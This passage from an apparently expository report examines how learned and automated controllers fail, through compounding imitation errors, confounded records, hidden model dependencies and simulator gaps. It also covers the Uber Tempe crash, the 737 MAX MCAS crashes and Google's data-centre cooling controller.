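Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts can draw different control structures from the same documents. Thomas reports that small teams with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results, but that learners need practice with an expert facilitator as well as reading and lectures. NRC staff noted that they had no criteria for judging whether the people who performed an STPA were competent, and suggested reactor operator licensing as a model.

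Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed. If one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 60, and about 10 are on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both teams had the same training and therefore the same blind spots.

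STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot rank the unreported override against the lost link. Its supporters reply that a probability for a design flaw is usually a guess. Carlucci and colleagues argue similarly that catastrophic loss of control has no past events to count and no agreed way to break it into measurable steps. Likelihood is easier to estimate for an ordinary plant, because once the analyst has identified the override scenario, the plant's logs may show how often operators leave an override on overnight. Researchers sponsored by EPRI have also put unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees, which shows whether an accident would need physical failures, digital ones or both. HAZCADS, EPRI's own procedure for digital equipment, uses STPA to determine hazards and their causes (EPRI 2022).

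The number of entries grows quickly. If the three controllers in the cooling plant have ten commands between them, the four types give 40 entries. Adding three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the load is high, a chiller is out or an override is on, creates eight sets of circumstances, so there are 320 combinations. Software can generate the combinations, but somebody has to judge them, and without probabilities it is hard to decide which to examine first. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model coarse for this reason.

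The analyst needs to write down each controller's process model, which is harder when the controller is learned. For the logic controller, this means reading a few variables in its program, and an operator can explain what the screen seems to show. A learned controller's process model changes whenever it retrains, as in the cooling trials, so the analyst cannot simply copy it out.

Analysts can reach some conclusions from the wiring diagram alone, without inspecting the networks. If an override and a change in the plant produce exactly the same inputs, the learned controller must respond to both in the same way, however well it has been trained. Once engineers supply the missing signal, the diagram shows that the information is available, but whether the controller uses it correctly depends on what it has learned from its data.

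## What learning from data added, 2010 to 2016

A hand-written controller can contain mistakes, but its rules do not depend on logged data. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers working on robots, hospital care and web services described several kinds of failure that come from learning. A controller's own mistakes can take it into situations missing from its training data, and the data may leave out work that people did. Retraining one model can disrupt another that nobody knew was connected to it. A controller trained in a simulator may also fail on old equipment that behaves differently from the simulated version.

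### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In imitation learning, software learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from a record of what the expert did in each situation. The usual training methods assume that new examples will resemble the training examples. That is reasonable for sorting photographs, but a driving controller's actions affect its next input. If it steers slightly wide, the next camera image shows the car closer to the edge than the expert ever drove, and the record may contain no example of how to steer back.

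Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert met, and that the task has T steps. At each step there is a chance of about ε that the learner makes its first mistake, which could spoil up to T steps. The extra cost can therefore reach the order of

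T × ε × T = εT²

The cost is much lower if the learner has the same error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. If each mistake then adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most uεT.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100, so the learner could get every step wrong. With u = 1, the second formula gives a single mistake. The figure of 100 is a ceiling, and a typical result would be lower. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for one example, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. It trains on correct previous items but in use has only its own last output. The expected number of mistakes is

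T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 29. The same formula describes a string of yes-or-no outputs in which one slip makes everything after it wrong, until a second slip happens to reverse the first. A test on the expert's data would have suggested one mistake in 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, and an expert then labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing video game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

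The improvement depends on u being small, which it is if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the cost is again of the order of εT². DAgger also requires running a half-trained controller that still makes mistakes. That is harmless in a video game, but *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rejects it for working chemical plants because of safety and expense.

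### Imitation errors in newer systems

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the growth with T² can be avoided. Training with a different measure of error, the log loss, can give a guarantee that does not worsen as the task gets longer. The result suits discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence, because a learner can copy them exactly, whereas its copy of a continuous value such as a steering angle is nearly always slightly off.

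Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of time steps, T, even if the machine is stable without any control. The result applies to learned controllers that respond smoothly and always take the same action in the same situation. The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's data. The right actions for one machine destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the expert closely risks destabilising whichever machine it is controlling. The Rohrs counterexample had a similar ambiguity, since the same data from calm operation fitted both a safe gain and a dangerous one. In a simulation of a difficult but stable system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any learned controller.

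Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this growth, and more complex controllers can reduce it. Many robots now use action chunking, in which the controller chooses a sequence of actions and carries out several before processing a new image. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Controllers succeeded 89.2% of the time with chunking and 68.9% of the time when they chose one action at a time from the latest image.

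Choosing one action at a time from an image several steps old did better still, at 94.0%. This is surprising because late readings made the cooling plant's swings grow. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an older image contains less of the accumulated error, so it is closer to what the human demonstrators saw. People also pause, for example when they take hold of a drawer handle, and a single current image does not show how long the pause has lasted. Compounding error is therefore only part of why the simplest controllers did badly.

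Robot developers still rely on corrections from people. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from its own attempts and from experts who took over by remote control. The training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but people still had to label the outcome of each attempt. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) lists accumulated control errors among the reasons that robots end up in situations their training data didn't cover, and describes human corrections as laborious to collect across many tasks. *OopsieRecover* (2026) needed only five to eight corrections per task to raise average progress on real tasks from 35.1% to 61.0%, which still left more than a third of the work undone on average.

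Language models can also make more mistakes because of their earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. A model that got 99% of steps right, with independent errors, would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. In the first experiment, where models answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below an even chance within 15 turns, despite near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

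### The asthma rule

A program can also learn a pattern that is accurate in the records but dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

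Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule linking asthma to lower risk might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody could find. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. It had also learned the asthma rule, but a person could see the weight for asthma and change it.

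Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate type of readable model on data from 14,199 patients, and it also linked asthma to lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected that earlier or more aggressive treatment explained those patterns too. An expert can delete or redraw such an effect, but only if they recognise it as wrong. Any doctor would question the asthma result, but a misleading effect that looks medically plausible could pass unnoticed.

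Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original version is right for insurers, who want to know what will happen under the usual care, but wrong for a hospital deciding who gets that care.

### A pressure that looks harmless

The same error could occur in an industrial plant. Suppose operators open a hand valve to release gas whenever the pressure in a tank exceeds 10 bar. The valve is old and has no sensor, so the plant's computer records the pressure but not the operators' action. The figures below are invented.

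| Pressure | Hours in the records | Hours in which operators released gas | Emergency shutdowns | Shutdowns per 100 hours, as recorded | Shutdowns per 100 hours if nobody releases gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 bar | 8,000 | 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 to 10 bar | 1,500 | 0 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Above 10 bar | 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.2 | 20.0 |

The third column and the last column are missing from the data. A model trained on the rest will estimate that pressure above 10 bar is five times safer than pressure between 8 and 10. If higher pressure also speeds up production, a learned controller is likely to raise it. Based on the records, running the plant above 10 bar for the 1,500 hours it spent between 8 and 10 should reduce shutdowns in those hours from 15 to 3. But if the operators have been told to leave the plant to the controller, there will be 300 shutdowns.

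If the operators keep opening the valve, the forecast may stay accurate for a while, but they will have to open it during 2,000 hours instead of 500. The controller then depends on work that is not in its data, and the operators may not know why their work has increased so much.

Ten times as many records of the same kind would give the same rates. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) makes the general point that extra data reduces random error but not the bias caused by hidden influences. A sensor on the hand valve would help the learner connect the low shutdown rate with the release of gas. But the records would still contain no hour above 10 bar without a release, so the learner could not work out the figure of 20 per 100 from them.

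Some medical researchers recommend prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) explains that such models ideally learn from randomised trials, but can use ordinary records if researchers adjust for the reasons behind each treatment. Neither option works for the tank, because the operators always acted, so the records don't show what happens when they don't, and no responsible manager would leave the valve closed at random to find out. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care is usually unethical for the same reason. Engineers would have to calculate the danger from the physics of the tank, or forbid the controller to exceed 10 bar.

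Another safeguard keeps a learned controller close to actions that are common in its records. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) explains that a learner that maximises a predicted score may otherwise favour combinations it has rarely encountered. In the tank, however, high pressure appears in 500 hours of apparently uneventful data. High pressure is dangerous when the valve is closed, and without a sensor the computer cannot tell whether it is closed.

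Researchers are still developing controllers that learn from this kind of record. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents historical plant data as an alternative when experiments on the plant would be too dangerous or expensive. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, operators still largely run start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade, so the records of these periods reflect a lot of human judgement. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that it can be impossible to record every factor behind past decisions. In medicine, *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (2026) lists confusion between treatments and outcomes as a limitation of its model, even though the model receives the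 treatments as inputs. These papers show that the conditions for the error remain common, but they do not show how often it has caused harm.

### Models that depend on one another

Programmers normally divide software into parts with fixed boundaries so that they can change one part without rechecking all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) drew on experience at Google to argue that learned models weaken these boundaries. One reason is entanglement, which means that a model combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter the weight it should give all the others.

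As a result, a correct repair can make the whole system worse. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand of 110 megawatts whenever the true figure is 100, and a second model, which schedules the generators, learns to divide the forecast by 1.1. If engineers then correct the forecast to 100, the second model still divides by 1.1 and schedules only 91 megawatts, nine too few. Recalibrating the thermometer that read 2°F high in the cooling trials could have had the same effect.

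The engineers who repair the forecast may not know that the scheduler uses it. In that case, the scheduler is what Sculley and colleagues call an undeclared consumer. It might read the forecast from a log file because a programmer with a deadline chose the most convenient signal. Access controls would require that programmer to ask for permission first. The forecasting team could also keep a frozen copy of the old model until every user is ready to switch, but somebody has to maintain the copy, and its forecasts get worse as demand changes.

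Hidden feedback loops are harder to find because two systems can influence each other without exchanging any data. Sculley and colleagues give the example of share-trading models at two investment firms, where a bug in one model changes prices and therefore what the other does. Suppose two generator controllers have each learned, while running alone, to correct any power shortfall in full. When the grid is 10 megawatts short, both add 10, which leaves a surplus of 10. Both then cut 10, and the grid is short again. In the equation for the cooling plant, the total correction k is now 2, exactly the limit for a system with no delay, so the swings never fade.

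A company can partly protect a model from its own influence by making some decisions at random or by keeping part of the training data beyond the model's reach. These measures do not reveal a loop that runs through another company's model, because neither company can see both models. Monitoring accuracy may not reveal a loop either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that a medical model can harm a group of patients without getting any worse at ranking patients by risk. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, doctors might withhold a treatment that would have helped, and the patients then do badly as predicted.

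The paper also shows that a model is useless for making decisions if its predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it, because a match at both times means that using it changed nothing. Accuracy can therefore drop after deployment because the model is helping, or stay steady while patients are being harmed. Staff need to check what happened to the patients as well as whether the forecasts were right.

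### Simulated valves and old ones

A controller can make its early mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone. But a simple simulator moves a valve exactly to the commanded position, while friction can hold an old valve still until the commanded position is far enough from its current one.

Suppose a valve should be 50% open but is at 49%. At each step the controller measures the error and corrects its command by half that amount. In the simulator the error halves every time and soon becomes negligible. The real valve sticks until the command is more than two percentage points from its position, then jumps to the command. The controller therefore keeps raising the command while the valve stays still, and on the fifth step the valve jumps to 51.5%. Three steps later it jumps back to 49.25%, and six steps after that it returns to 51.5%. The valve repeats this limit cycle indefinitely, even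 though the controller passed its test in the simulator and the valve may be within the manufacturer's tolerance.

Backlash, or slack in a mechanical linkage, can cause similar trouble, as engineers found when they connected the MH-96 to the X-15's controls. Leaving sensor delay out of a simulation is just as serious. A controller trained with a simulated sensor that responds promptly could easily learn a correction that is too large for a sensor that responds late, as the combined correction was in the cooling plant.

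Engineers often respond by randomly varying the simulator's friction, slack and delay during training, so that the controller has to cope with a range of conditions. This only covers faults that somebody thought to include, and a controller that must work with the worst valve may be needlessly slow with a good one. Engineers can also measure the real equipment and adjust the simulator to match, but the simulator becomes less accurate as the equipment wears. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* reports that each plant still needs substantial work to keep its process model up to date as equipment, raw materials and operating conditions change.

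Training on the plant's records avoids using a simulator, but those records can hide the operators' work, as they did for the tank. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* notes that plant records and simulators may define actions differently, which makes them harder to combine. For instance, a simulator might record a valve's actual position, while the plant's log records the position somebody requested. If the valve sticks, the two can differ by up to two points.

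Replacing the valve may be the cheapest solution, but the controller then needs retraining or at least retesting. If it has learned to push the command two points too far to free the old valve, it will overshoot by two points with the new one.

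## Two failures of the human backup, 2018 and 2019

When engineers doubt that a controller can handle every situation, they often make a person the backup. Uber did this with the self-driving cars it tested in Tempe, Arizona, and Boeing did it with a new automatic function on the 737 MAX airliner. Neither company had tested whether people could do the job in the conditions they would face. A pedestrian died in Tempe, and 346 people died in two MAX crashes.

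### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the system's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the times below.

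| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
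| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The log shows no sensor or system failure. The sensors detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as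 a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The NTSB notes that developers of such systems rely on machine learning, but Uber's engineers designed the rules that mattered most here, for discarding an object's history and for holding back the brakes.

### How the operator became the only barrier

Uber delayed hard braking for one second because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the system alerted the operator only when the second ended, which in Tempe was 0.2 seconds before impact.

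After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. These were 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which deceleration increased. Otherwise, it slowed gently and sounded the alert, so it braked least in the most serious emergencies.

A rough calculation shows how much these limits mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left. Even at a constant 7 metres per second squared it needed

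19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. If it had begun braking immediately, but with the slow build-up, it would have hit Herzberg at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. With a build-up four times as fast, which Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been in the low twenties. Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved much less than changing both.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, and its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The results may be optimistic,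 because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than the 43 mph limit for pedestrian detection. But when Thatcham Research, a British research group, staged a similar crossing with a dummy and a standard XC90, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made logging easier, and using one operator per car let Uber run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to log events, and nobody else in the car would notice if she stopped watching. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

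Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

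The safety driver had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down lasted about five seconds and ended about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time.

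Each of Uber's decisions had a practical reason, and each was easier to accept because an operator was there to cover the remaining risk. By March 2018 the system relied on her to compensate for poor predictions, delayed braking, the disabled factory emergency braking and the lack of a second operator. If she looked away, nothing else compensated for any of these weaknesses.

### A new trim command for an old aircraft

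The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed rules written entirely by engineers. It was not a learned controller, and its rules did not change with data or experience.

The 737 first flew in 1967. Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines in redesigned housings, and its tests showed that these pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. On China Airlines Flight 140, the stabiliser had moved in the nose-up direction, but the pilots were also working against it.

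The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes how MCAS originally worked. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough. The pilot could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

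With a correct reading, repeating the command made some sense, since the nose really was too high. With a false one, the commands could continue for as long as the conditions held. Suppose that each command moves the stabiliser by m and the pilot then moves it back by p. After n rounds it is out of position by

n(m − p)

If the pilot undoes 80% of each MCAS command, five commands leave the aircraft as far out of trim as one uncorrected command. The error keeps growing as MCAS repeats the command, unless the pilot fully reverses it each time.

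### Three flights with false readings

On 28 October 2018 the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The crew completed the flight using the manual trim wheel and reported several warnings to an engineer.

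Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610, with the same false reading. They countered the first two nose-down commands from MCAS and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept it inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each command until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people aboard died.

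On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's reading. The aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

The false readings also set off other warnings on all three flights. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS command and deal with it, as the table shows.

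| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column | These signs appeared along with a stall warning and conflicting speeds and heights |
| The pilot would act immediately to relieve the force on the column | The Ethiopian captain began trimming about 12 seconds after the first command began, and only partly reversed it |
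| Pilots would treat a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow that procedure | The movement kept stopping and restarting, and no crew began the procedure during the first command |
| Pilots would not need exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew disconnected the motor but still had to keep pulling on the column, because the aircraft remained out of trim |

The FAA guidance that the NTSB quotes uses the word "immediate" without giving a number of seconds. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with that guidance, and the company used them for all its models. The crews did the first thing Boeing expected, which was to trim back, and the Flight 610 crew did so repeatedly. But they did not quickly recognise that the repeated stabiliser movements called for the cutout switches.

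### Tests without the difficult part

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to judge how dangerous an unwanted MCAS command would be. The simulator moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the column force and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the command, so the pilots did not face a shaking column or instruments that disagreed. The company told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the stabiliser movement, whatever the cause. The test was adequate for that purpose, but on the real flights the false reading also made the column shake and the instruments disagree, which distracted the pilots.

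The result helped to set the hazard's official severity. Boeing classed an unwanted command in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. An optimistic view of the pilots could therefore justify weaker safeguards, which made the aircraft more dependent on the pilots. In March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, pilots assessed the hazard in the simulator again and the class stayed the same.

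Three flights are a small sample, but they are hard to reconcile with a dependable human backup. If crews recovered from this fault 99% of the time, the chance of two or more crashes in three flights would be about 3 in 10,000. With a 90% recovery rate, it would be about 3 in 100. These estimates are rough because they treat the flights as independent and assume that no other crew encountered the fault and recovered unnoticed.

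Uber's training had a similar gap. Trainees on a closed course practised spotting motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and they had to pass a driving test. This tested whether someone expecting a hazard could react to it, but not whether the same person would still be watching on the seventy-fourth uneventful trip. Laboratory work on complacency, and Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" before it, had given good reason to doubt that they would. Uber could have checked, because its cameras recorded where operators looked. Boeing could have fed a false angle-of-attack reading into its simulator and let all the warnings sound. Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, so they would probably have done better there than in flight, but the test would have included the confusion that the crews later faced.

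The problem was already known in aviation. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design and called for better ways to check assumptions about how people would respond. The NTSB also compares the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when successive failure messages did not help the crew identify what was wrong.

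### Conduct, maintenance and design

The official finding on the Tempe crash considerably supports those who blame the operator. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. By streaming a show, the operator deliberately broke a rule she knew, which is hard to describe as following her training. The crash was therefore not a purely emergent failure.

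But the NTSB also called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It directed its six recommendations at the federal road safety agency, Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities, and Uber, and none at drivers. That emphasis seems right, because dismissing one operator would have left the same car relying on a single human backup, and Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones.

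The case for blaming maintenance and crews is stronger for Lion Air than for the MAX crashes as a whole. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated Flight 610's faulty sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and the FAA revoked the shop's certificate. The previous day's crew had also survived the fault. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, which *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) summarises as failings in design and certification combined with maintenance problems and pilot errors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes Boeing as the catalyst in the investigators' account, but adds that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. The Jakarta Post (2019) also notes the lack of information on how to deal with such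 a failure.

The Ethiopian crash makes it harder to treat any of the local factors as decisive, because it involved another airline, another crew and a much larger sensor error. By then the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to turn off the trim motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. The crew did so after MCAS's second nose-down command. The recorder data suggest that they turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact. They made two brief attempts to trim the nose up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Turning the motor back on went against the revised procedure, but the crew were still holding up the nose of an aircraft that was badly out of trim. In both crashes, the aircraft's design allowed one false reading to move the stabiliser repeatedly and set off many other warnings.

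The NTSB did not determine how much the pilots contributed. It based its recommendations on preliminary accident reports and said it had not analysed the pilots' actions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. That is enough to show that the safety argument was unsound, even if better-trained crews might have saved both aircraft.

### What regulators and companies changed

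After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive changing the flight manual, and after the Ethiopian crash it grounded the MAX (FAA, 2021). In the four months between those actions, the main protection was therefore better-informed pilots. In its review of Boeing's redesign, the FAA (2022) treated MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

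The FAA also asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the aircraft. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), delivered that October, found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess it properly and that some Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures", as AIN (2019) reported. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately, and the certification rules had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft. One of the panel's 12 recommendations was to pay more attention to how pilots handle automation, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX*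 (2019).

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA about the untested assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure. It recommended that manufacturers relying on this assumption, for the MAX or other airliners, consider every alert that could accompany the failure. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated ways to test such assumptions and write those methods into its rules, and that aircraft help pilots see which action matters most when several alarms sound together.

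Uber changed more after the Tempe crash than its regulators did. When it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, each car had two people in it and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had resolved the technical conflict that had justified switching it off, by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

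Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state still had no special requirements for other companies testing with an operator on board. Submitting a safety assessment to the federal government was voluntary. Sixteen developers had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB wanted the assessments to be compulsory and the federal agency to evaluate them. Pennsylvania issued voluntary guidance in July 2018, and officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance asked companies to put a second person in the car or give a lone operator extra training. Neither option suits a driverless taxi, which has no operator on board and depends on remote assistance.

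## Learned control in working plants, 2016 to 2026

When a company puts a learned controller in charge of a building or a chemical plant, the old control system usually stays connected and can take over again. This makes these sites safer than public roads for trying learned controllers, a few of which have run real equipment for months or years. Most public information about the results comes from the companies involved.

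### Data-centre cooling at Google

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40%. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

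The software ran in the cloud, took readings from thousands of sensors and chose actions much as the controller in the later building trials did. It discarded any action that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' safety limits. The control system on site then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. This second check could catch a bug in the cloud software, but not a wrong limit that staff had entered in both systems. Operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings.

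Gamble and Gao report that when direct control began, cooling efficiency was 12% better than in the past, and nine months later it was about 30% better. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) covered the change, but its figures also came from Google. A comparison with past performance cannot separate the controller's effect from the effects of other changes made in the same period, such as new equipment.

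Later researchers have treated these claims cautiously. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism of the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It gives more weight to a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres from model predictive control, which chooses actions by forecasting their effects with a model of the process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one used there. Whether the data centres used reinforcement learning matters little for safety, since networks fitted to data were choosing the settings either way.

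### Stronger evidence from two buildings

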